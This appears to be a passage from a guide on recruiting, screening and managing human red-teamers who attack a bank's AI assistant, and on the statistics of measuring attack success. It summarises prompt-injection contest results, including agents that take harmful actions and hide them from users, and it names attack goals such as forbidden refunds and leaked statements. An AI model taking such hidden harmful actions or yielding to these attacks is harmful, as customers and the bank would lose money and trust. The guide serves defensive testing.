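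A judge's background can affect how they rate replies that might insult or discriminate against a group. When Weidinger and colleagues tested for hate speech and stereotypes, judges from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other judges. (Their text gives 30% instead of 39%, which does not fit their results for the two separate rules.) The difference was clear for hate speech, at 50% against 41%, but for stereotypes it was small enough to be due to chance.

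Matching the attackers to the targeted group made no clear difference. Matched attackers broke the intended rule in 26% of conversations, against 29% for other attackers. If the bank has little money for matching, it should therefore spend it on matching the judges. Customers who have been in debt might notice that a reply about missed payments is demeaning when a software tester would not, though either could see that £950 has left an account.

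Weidinger and colleagues also had a sensible way to handle disagreement. Two people separately rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations before giving another rating. Some disagreements came from unclear instructions, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. If the bank often needs a third rater, it should check the wording of its rules before replacing the first two.

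### Employees, contractors or a crowd

| Testers | Advantages | Disadvantages | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Know the bank's rules and can test again after every change | Have other work, and may share the developers' assumptions | An outsider quickly finds several faults that they missed |
| Contractors | Bring skills that the bank lacks | Need time to learn the product | Many of their reports describe behaviour that the bank allows |
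| Crowd | Brings many people with different ideas | Creates a lot of judging work and is harder to supervise | Most reports repeat a few easy faults |

Crowds can also make poor judges. One interviewee, who had hired anonymous workers on the online task site Amazon Mechanical Turk, worried that they might rush to earn money. Another had helped run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, far too many for people to read. Crowds are therefore better suited to goals that software can check, such as transferring money to an account, than to goals that need careful reading.

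It would be risky for the bank to rely on employees or contractors alone. Employees can set the goals, judge the replies and repeat the tests, while contractors do most of the attacking.

 The bank should use a crowd only on a copy of the assistant that contains invented customers.

The bank should get permission from the model's supplier before anyone tests it. One interviewee's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models after its red-teaming work triggered a warning about the terms of use.

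Job titles are a poor way to choose candidates. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed included a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers had looked for people prominent in online discussions of jailbreaking, so the sample doesn't show how many artists would be good at jailbreaking. But an advertisement that required a computer science degree would have excluded some capable people. Recruiting only through those online groups would produce a mostly male team, since 24 of the 28 interviewees said they were men.

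European rules require people who test banks' live systems to have years of experience, but neither that experience nor a course certificate shows that someone can attack a model. If a training company claims that its graduates find more faults, the bank should ask how many they found compared with other people who tested the same system.

### A two-hour screening exercise

A practical exercise lets the bank watch candidates do a small part of the job. The bank makes a practice copy of the assistant, fills it with invented customers and plants known faults. Candidates get the refund policy, a customer login, an email account and access to the payment and tool records. The bank resets the copy after each person so that they all attack the same version, and it gives them all the same AI help if it allows any.

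The first five minutes are for instructions. The rest of the time goes to three tasks, each worth 20 marks:

| Task | What the candidate does | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, 45 minutes | Tries to win a forbidden refund in up to six separate conversations | 2 for trying the plain request first, 5 for a refund that appears in the payment record, 5 for another in a new conversation, 5 for adapting to the replies, 3 for correctly reporting which attempts worked |
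| Technical, 40 minutes | Looks for three planted faults, in account lookup, the daily refund total and the handling of attachments, without knowing where they are | 4 for listing what the assistant reads and which tools it can use, 4 for each fault demonstrated (2 if only explained), 4 for proposing a fix that works whatever the model writes |
| Judging, 30 minutes | Labels 12 short records, six of which show real failures | 1 for each correct label, −1 for each wrong one and 0 for "unsure", 4 for citing the evidence that decides each case, 4 for grouping failures that have the same cause |

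The second refund earns extra marks because a single success can easily be luck. Suppose a good candidate's approach works in 30% of conversations and a weak candidate's works in 5%. If the six conversations are independent, the good candidate has an 88% chance of at least one refund, but the weak one still has a 26% chance. The chance of two or more is 58% for the good candidate and 3% for the weak one. Many good candidates still won't get a second refund, so half of the marks depend on how candidates work.

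The judging records should include the cases that testers are most likely to misjudge. In one, the assistant claims to have paid a refund, but no payment was recorded. In another, it makes a forbidden payment and then refuses the request in the chat. Some records of correct behavior should look suspicious, such as one with an unusually large refund that the policy allows. Refund staff should agree on the answers beforehand and remove any record they can't agree on.

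A candidate who guesses every label will average about zero for the labels. But 12 records are too few to measure judgement precisely. A candidate who spots five of the six failures could plausibly have a true detection rate between 44% and 97%.

The bank should keep the three scores separate. A candidate with 18 for persuasion, 4 for technical work and 10 for judging has a total of 32, less than the 36 of someone with 12 for each, but may be the persuader the team lacks. A reasonable starting rule is to require at least 12 marks in the candidate's main task, and at least 12 for judging from anyone who will decide what counts as a failure. Before using these thresholds, the bank should try the exercise on a few colleagues and experienced testers, and replace any fault that everyone or nobody finds.

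Two hours is too short to show how someone handles a problem that takes all day. The bank could offer the best candidates a paid trial day, which would cost more but show how persistent they are and how well they keep records.

Nobody has tested whether scores on this exercise predict what people find in a real product. The bank can begin to check by comparing its testers' scores with the faults they later find. But if it hires only people with high scores, it will have no lower scorers to compare them with, so it should occasionally hire someone whose score is close to the threshold.

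### Training and steering the testers

Training based on a list of known attacks is easy to organise but goes out of date. Inie and colleagues found that specific techniques tend to become obsolete sooner than the broader strategies behind them. A member of one professional red team told them that the team had started with an academic framework, then gone "back to square one" and experimented the way people on Twitter were.

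New testers can instead practise on the copy with known faults, alongside an experienced colleague. A useful exercise is to write down the expected result of each attempt before making it. The interviewees considered intuition important, and beginners could use these predictions to check whether their own intuition was improving.

The testers also need to learn to keep records. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no structured way of storing their prompts and results, and many thought they should. The bank's testers should record the version of the assistant, the goal, the full conversation, the tool activity and the time spent. A colleague may need several tries to repeat an attack from these notes, because the model's responses vary randomly. If the colleague still cannot repeat it, the training has not worked.

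Testers also need some direction while they work. In the DeepMind study, software filled in a template to give them different instructions for each conversation. The instructions could specify the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a demographic group to target and a topic, which the tester chose. The 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations.

The bank could vary the attack goal, the route and the type of customer in the same way. Random assignment would make it easier to see which combinations cause trouble, but each added factor multiplies the number of tests. With five goals and three routes, 20 attempts at each combination come to 300, or 58 hours of attacking at the DeepMind study's average of 11.6 minutes per conversation. If the bank adds four types of customer and wants equally precise results for every combination, it needs 1,200 attempts, or 232 hours.

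Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that detailed instructions may prevent specialists from using their expertise, and suggest treating the instructions as starting points instead. The bank could give beginners firm assignments and let specialists depart from theirs. Beginners who keep reporting the same fault probably need more direction, while specialists whose notes are full of promising ideas they had no time to try need more freedom.

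There is no standard training programme for testers. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) announced a workshop on ways to support them, including shared scenario libraries and methods for aligning automated tests with human expertise.

### Hours and pay

Most of the non-professionals Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. One described being "trapped for an hour or two" by something they hadn't meant to try. Such persistence can uncover unexpected faults, but it can also use up time meant for other goals.

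Setting fixed hours for each goal ensures that testers attempt every goal. Letting them continue for as long as they make progress is better for finding difficult faults. The bank can combine the two by setting a minimum number of hours for each goal and keeping some hours in reserve. If testers are still finding new faults in the final hours, the bank has stopped too early.

Judging can take as long as attacking. The DeepMind study used 1,614 hours for attacks and 1,622 for judging. The bank may need less judging time per hour of attack, because software can check payments, but if it budgets only for attackers, many conversations will go unread.

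The DeepMind team paid people for their time, at or above the local living wage, so they had no reason to rush. Contests usually pay for success, which can attract skilled people and motivate them to continue. But paying for each success also encourages people to submit many versions of one easy fault. If the bank offers a bonus, it should pay for distinct faults that the judges have confirmed.

### Protecting testers from harmful material

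Red-teaming a model can be distressing, even though the tester doesn't have to face a deceived employee afterwards. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that testers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety problem, and that some of the harm comes from acting as an adversary. A tester may have to write threats or abuse as well as read the replies.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares testers with content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Testers may also have to study hateful groups to imitate them. These are good reasons for caution, but they do not show how often testers suffer similar harm.

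Testing a bank's assistant will usually be milder, but some customers write to their bank in desperation. Microsoft's red team has tested how models respond to users who are grieving or say they intend to harm themselves. If the bank includes such scenarios, someone with mental health expertise should help write them and judge the replies.

The bank can reduce testers' exposure to upsetting replies by having software sort them first, or spread it by rotating people between goals. Sorting software may hide failures that testers needed to see. Rotation avoids that problem but exposes more people. Counselling helps those who have had a bad experience, and should be available whichever method the bank chooses.

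The tasks in the DeepMind study included rest and opt-out steps, but the study did not measure whether they helped. The bank should tell candidates what they may see before they accept the work, and let them refuse a scenario without losing pay. Both protections must also cover contractors and crowd workers, because volunteers and crowd workers have only the support organisers choose to provide.

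If testers often refuse one scenario, it may need to be changed or given to someone else. If nobody refuses, the material may be harmless, or testers may fear that refusing will lose them future work. Someone other than their manager should ask them why in private.

### Two staffing plans for the bank

The following plans cover one round of testing in one language. They assume that the practice copy and an automated attack program already exist. The hours include preparation and reports, but not recruitment or repairs.

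| Role | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Test lead, a bank employee | 16 hours | 60 hours |
| Persuasion testers | 1 contractor, 24 hours | 2 contractors, 120 hours in total |
| Technical testers | 1 contractor, 32 hours | 2 contractors, 140 hours in total |
| Refund specialists, who judge replies and test factual answers | 1 employee, 24 hours | 2 employees, 100 hours in total |
| Further judge for disputed cases | 1 employee, 8 hours | 1 employee, 60 hours |
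| Engineer to run automated attacks | 1 employee, 8 hours | 1 employee, 70 hours |
| Customers from affected groups, as judges | None | 6 people, 30 hours in total |
| Welfare support and debriefing | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| **Total** | **120 hours** | **600 hours** |

The seven specialists who attacked the picture-based defence cost about $139 an hour. At that rate, the small plan would cost about $16,700 and the larger one $83,400. The rate may be lower for employees and higher for scarce specialists.

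In the small plan, the two contractors should spend their last four hours working together on attacks that need both skills. In the larger plan, the two people in each attacking role should work separately at first, so that one person's ideas don't limit the other's.

The larger budget makes rare faults much easier to find. Suppose the persuasion testers spend half their time in conversations that average 11.6 minutes, split equally between trying to win forbidden refunds and trying to obtain scam messages. The small plan then allows about 31 conversations for each goal, and the larger one about 155. If an attack works once in every 100 independent conversations, testers have a 27% chance of seeing it succeed at least once under the small plan and a 79% chance under the larger one.

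If the bank can afford slightly more than the small plan, it should first pay for some hours from a second refund specialist. The two specialists could then judge the doubtful replies separately, and the contractors would not have to decide whether their own attacks had worked.

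## Separating the tester's skill from the system's weakness

Suppose beginners make 100 attacks on version A of the bank's assistant and 4 succeed, while specialists make 100 attacks on version B and 20 succeed. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the bank still can't tell which version is safer, because it changed the testers as well as the assistant.

The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 1 to 24 for the beginners and 1 to 4 for the specialists, a sixfold difference. Very different explanations fit both results:

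| Explanation | Beginners on A | Specialists on A | Beginners on B | Specialists on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is weaker, and specialists are no better than beginners | 4% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| The versions are equally strong, and specialists have 6 times the odds of beginners | 4% | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| B is stronger and halves the odds, but specialists have 12 times the odds of beginners | 4% | 33% | 2% | 20% |

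The bank has measured only beginners on A and specialists on B. Thousands more attacks of the same kind would make the 4% and the 20% more precise, but would not fill in the two middle columns, which require testing specialists on A and beginners on B.

### Having every tester attack both versions

The bank can fill the gaps by having every tester attack both versions with the same time, access, tools and instructions. A random half of the testers should start with version A and the rest with version B, since people bring ideas from the first version to the second. Testers also shouldn't know which version they are attacking, because someone who has heard that version B has a new filter might give up early.

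Equal time lets quick testers make more tries. That speed is part of their skill, so the bank should score whole sessions by whether the tester reached the goal before time ran out. It can then fit this statistical model:

logit(*pᵢⱼₖ*) = *μ* + *tᵢ* + *sⱼ* + *cₖ*

Here *pᵢⱼₖ* is the chance that tester *i* succeeds against system *j* in scenario *k*, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, as in the forecast for human testers. The baseline is *μ*, *t* is the tester's skill, *s* is the system's weakness, and *c* is how easy the scenario is. Adding a term to the logit multiplies the odds.

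Suppose 100 beginners and 100 specialists each spend one 30-minute session on each of two scenarios in both versions. These are the invented numbers of successes out of 100:

| | Forbidden refund, A | Forbidden refund, B | Leaked statement, A | Leaked statement, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Specialists | 44 | 28 | 21 | 12 |

Beginners still succeed 4% of the time on version A, and specialists 20% of the time on version B. But for specialists seeking a refund, the odds of success fall by about half, from 44/56 on version A to 28/72 on version B. The odds also fall by about half in the other three comparisons between the versions. Specialists' odds of success are 12 to 14 times those of beginners, and the odds of getting a refund are about three times those of getting a statement.

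Taking logarithms gives −0.69 for version B, 2.54 for specialists and 1.10 for the refund scenario. The baseline, a beginner trying to get a statement from version A, is −3.86. For a specialist seeking a refund from version B, the terms add up to −0.91, which is a 29% chance of success, close to the 28% observed. Version B's negative term means it is safer than version A, although testers' success rate against it was five times as high in the original test.

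If the sessions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the odds on B to the odds on A is about 0.32 to 0.77. The beginners did half the testing but supplied only about an eighth of the information about the difference between the versions, because they rarely succeeded. A bank comparing versions should therefore mostly use testers who can break at least one of them.

In a real analysis, each tester would have a separate skill term. Analysts usually assume that these terms follow a bell curve and estimate its width, which indicates how much the results might change with different testers. This assumption can be wrong. In a pilot for *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), an experiment that pairs each person with several kinds of AI partner, people tended to succeed either consistently or rarely. If testers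 split the same way, a single bell curve will describe their skill poorly.

The model also assumes that a tester's advantage is the same on both versions, but a daily refund limit would stop the technical tester's five £190 refunds and not the persuader's £45 refund. Analysts can add a term for each combination of tester and system, but they need many testers to tell whether the pattern would hold for other people. With only two testers, the bank should report both sets of results instead of an average.

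Researchers have used such models for years. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) compared how accurately people with different training assessed software vulnerabilities, allowing for differences between individuals and between vulnerabilities. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) included a separate term for each of its roughly 300 testers, because different people had attacked different language models, and its main results held. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a NIST publication, recommended similar models for AI benchmarks, partly because they also estimate how hard each question is.

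### The same instructions for everyone

If the two groups get different instructions, the bank may mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference in skill. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers into 45 versions. They had one AI attacker follow each version against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

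Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). But whether a version of the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts it came from, so other features of those texts might explain the differences.

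The researchers varied how precisely the instructions named the harm. Success was highest, at 18.3%, when the instructions named only a broad area such as physical harm, compared with 16.1% for a narrower category and 17.3% for a specific example. These differences are small, and the whole statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in success by one common measure. The experiment also used no human attackers, and people might follow instructions less literally. Still, the bank loses nothing by giving everyone the same instructions.

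### OpenAI's test with 127 workers

OpenAI came close to the crossed design when it tested whether training had made a small model better at obeying its developers over its users. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), 127 remote workers in the United States attacked three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a specially trained version called GPT-5-Mini-R, and GPT-5-Mini-R with an output monitor that blocked replies breaking the rules.

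There were 19 types of task, such as getting the model to reveal a PIN that its instructions told it to keep secret. Each worker attacked ten combinations of system and task type and never had the same task type twice, which limited how much they could reuse from one system to the next. The same pool of people attacked all three systems:

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attack succeeded | Approximate 95% interval |
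|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 31% to 42% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 8% to 16% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 5% to 11% |

Guo and colleagues do not report intervals. The intervals in the table treat the tasks as independent, which is a simplification because each worker did several tasks.

The fall from 36.2% to 11.7% is far too large to be chance, and a difference in skill is unlikely to explain it. Workers also made more attempts against the trained model, so unequal effort would have made the improvement look smaller. The evidence for the monitor is much weaker. The further fall of 4.6 points has a 95% interval from about zero to 10 points, and workers made 18% fewer attempts when the monitor was on.

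The way OpenAI paid the workers may have affected their effort. On top of base pay, it offered a bounty for each combination, which grew by $30 for every worker who attacked it and was split among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 workers and a bounty of $510. At the average success rates, about six workers would split the bounty for GPT-5-Mini and get about $83 each, while two would split it for GPT-5-Mini-R and get about $255 each. Splitting the bounty discouraged workers from sharing their methods, as OpenAI intended, but it also gave them more reason to persist with the harder systems if they could tell which those were.

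Ten combinations for each of 127 workers would make 1,270 tasks, but the results cover only 804. If workers abandoned the missing tasks as hopeless, the true success rates are lower. The three systems have nearly equal numbers of tasks, which is reassuring, but the workers who gave up on one system may have differed from those who gave up on another.

The paper also does not report how much the workers differed. OpenAI could estimate that from the same records by adding a term for each worker. It would then know whether a few people achieved most of the successes, and how much the 11.7% might change with a different 127 workers.

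### Attempts, submissions and people

Guo and colleagues also report per-attempt success rates of 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%. Dividing successful tasks by total attempts gives about 1.1%, 0.2% and 0.2%. They may have counted several successes in one task or averaged the workers' individual rates, but they do not explain the calculation.

The indirect-injection contest that Gray Swan described in March 2026 has clearer definitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* defines a chat as one try at an attack, after which the participant sees the agent's response, and a submission as an attack that the participant then asks the organisers to judge. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 8,648 successes, or 12.8% of 67,634 submissions and 3.2% of 271,588 chats.

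Participants made about four chats for each submission and presumably submitted the attacks that seemed to have worked. The 12.8% success rate per submission therefore depends partly on how well they recognised a success. Someone who submits everything will have a lower rate than an equally good attacker who submits only the best attempts. The 3.2% rate per chat avoids this problem, but it counts unsubmitted successful attacks as failures.

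Neither rate describes a typical participant. The 464 participants averaged about 19 successes each, but the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. If the same 50 people produced 88% of both the chats and the successes, they had more successes only because they made more attempts. But the paper may have ranked people separately for each count, so the top 50 may be different people in each ranking.

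The organisers attribute the differences in attack success rates to the models themselves. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates. The models also had false names, so participants could not choose one for its weak reputation. But the attackers may not have been equally skilled across models, and participants who wanted quick successes could switch until they found the weaker models.

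The scenarios also differed between models. Three models could not process images, so they were tested on 29 scenarios instead of 37. The other eight required the agent to operate a screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in these, where attacks on it succeeded 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% in scenarios with ordinary tools. Without those eight, Gemini would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin. A bank comparing two suppliers' models should include only the scenarios on which both were tested, or use a statistical model with a term for each scenario.

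### Sixty failures

A test with no successes does not prove that the success rate is zero. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which such a run of failures would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 60 attempts, *p* is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer, 5%. To get the bound below 1%, the bank would need 299 failed attempts in a row.

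This bound applies only to testers like those who made the attempts. If the 60 failures came from beginners, their true success rate could still be just under 5%. If specialists had 13 times those odds of success, as in the invented table, they would succeed about 40% of the time.

The attempts also have to be independent. Sixty small variations on one message are closer to a single attempt, because whatever stops one will probably stop the rest. If the bank spread the 60 attempts evenly over 20 scenarios, the bound applies to the average scenario. Each scenario had only three attempts, and three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

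Participants in the Gray Swan contest broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, over about 12,000 chats, an average of 324 per scenario. If all 324 attempts in a scenario failed and were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.9%. But participants chose which scenarios to attack, so some of the 24 unbroken ones may have had far fewer attempts, and many attempts probably reused the same ideas.

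### Faults that nobody found

Two testers who work separately can give a rough idea of how many faults remain. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second tester found half of the first tester's faults. If that tester also found half of all the faults, the 10 on the second list imply a total of 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different faults, so about four remain to be found. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) calls this method the Lincoln Index and describes a version for software in which one team reviews the code and leaves the faults in place for another team to find.

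The estimate is usually too low because some faults are easier to find than others, and both testers find the easy ones. Suppose an application has 10 easy faults, which each tester finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each tester finds 10 faults, 6.6 of which the other also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 15, half the true number.

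Testers with different skills can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. The bank's persuader found three faults and its technical tester found four, with one in common, so the formula gives a total of 12, but the list had only seven. The method therefore works best with two testers who have the same kind of skill, and then it covers only the faults that such testers can find.

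Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. If the testers had four faults in common instead of six, the estimate would have been 30, and with eight it would have been 15. The estimate also depends on what counts as one fault. If one tester lists every successful wording separately while the other groups them by cause, the overlap means very little.

Another method is to plant faults, as in the screening exercise, and see what share the testers find. If they find 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones, the estimated total of real faults is 15. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

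Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that anyone can find every vulnerability and sees no reason to believe that their number is limited in practice. He recommends fixing faults quickly and designing systems that can withstand them. An estimate that four faults remain can help the bank decide whether to pay for another week of testing, but it is not a good reason to remove the £200 limit from the payment software.

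### When judges disagree

Two judges can agree on nearly every attack and still disagree about most of the successes. Suppose they read 200 attacks and each marks 10 as successful, with 5 in common. They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%. But of the 15 attacks that at least one of them called a success, they agree on only 5.

The bank should report the success rate under both a strict and a lenient rule. Here it is 2.5% if both judges must agree that an attack succeeded and 7.5% if one is enough. If version B looks safer under both rules, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice between versions. If which version looks safer depends on the rule, someone has to settle the disputed cases before comparing the versions.

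Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which such a reversal occurred. A judge using fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared safer.

Using the same judge for both systems does not solve the problem, because the judge may make different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail in 50% of attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable replies on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

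Rearranging the earlier formula for judging errors gives a corrected rate from the measured rate *m*, the share *t* of real failures caught and the share *f* of sound replies wrongly flagged:

(*m* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

For the first system this is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%, and for the second it is also 50%. To use the correction, the bank needs people to check a sample of attacks on each system, including some that the judge called failures. When successes are rare, checking every reported success by hand may be better.

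A judge can also make different errors for different testers. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks using nonsense strings may provoke confused replies, which commonly used judges mistake for harmful ones. A technical tester who uses such strings could then look more skilled than a persuader whose attacks draw replies that are easier to judge. The bank should therefore check samples from each kind of tester, without telling the checkers who made each attack.

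Sometimes judges disagree because they are measuring different things. In most of the Gray Swan scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final reply hid this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attacks and was judged to have hidden it in about 53% of those, which gives the published figure of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were about 2%, 24% and 0.5%. Gemini was therefore about 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the published measure, but only about 8 times as vulnerable by harmful actions alone. The bank would probably care more about the second comparison, since it loses the money whether or not the assistant tells the user about the transfer.

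### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and measure them accurately. One study they criticise reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak, scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, and 31% for an older one, scored on a single reply.

To avoid such mistakes, they recommend that researchers first define what counts as success, which goals they will test, and the conditions, including the attackers' resources and information. For human testing, the conditions should also include the testers' skill. Instead of reporting only that "Version B has a 20% success rate", a team could report that "contractors with two years' experience of attacking models reached 20% of these goals within 30 minutes", which another team can try to reproduce.

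The bank needs a fair comparison when it claims that one version is safer than another, that a repair has worked, or that one tester is better than another. It doesn't need one if it only wants to find and repair faults, because one real leak of a customer's statement justifies a repair, whoever found it.

### What to report about the testers

Companies have often left out the details readers need for such comparisons. In their 2024 review of six exercises, Feffer and colleagues found no reporting standard. Organisers usually disclosed costs such as hourly pay for crowdsourced teams, but not for expert teams. The researchers proposed questions for organisers about how they chose the team, its expertise and incentives, and the time, access and tools it had.

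The 2026 study of instructions argues that success rates can't be interpreted without the instructions used to produce them. This claim is fair for comparisons between success rates, but too strong for a single confirmed fault. If publishing the full instructions would be dangerous, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing their main features instead.

A report on the bank's assistant should state at least these facts:

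| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| How many people tested, and how the bank chose them | Four contractors, chosen from 19 applicants by a practical exercise |
| Their experience of attacking models, social engineering, software security and banking, and who checked it | Two had attacked models for over a year, according to their references, and none had worked in a bank |
| Any stake in the result | None had helped to build the assistant |
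| Who attacked which version and scenario, and in what order | All four attacked both versions, and two started with version A |
| Each person's time and number of attempts | 60 hours each, with between 210 and 640 attempts |
| Access and information | A customer login and an email account, but not the system prompt |
| Tools and AI help | The same AI writing assistant for everyone, and no automated attacks |
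| Instructions | Full text attached |
| Pay | An hourly rate, plus a bonus for each distinct confirmed fault |
| Contact between testers | They worked alone until the last day |
| Unfinished work | Three abandoned sessions, counted as failures |
| Who judged the attacks, and what they knew | Two refund specialists who did not know the tester or the version |
| Results for each tester, without names | Successes and sessions for each person, version and scenario |
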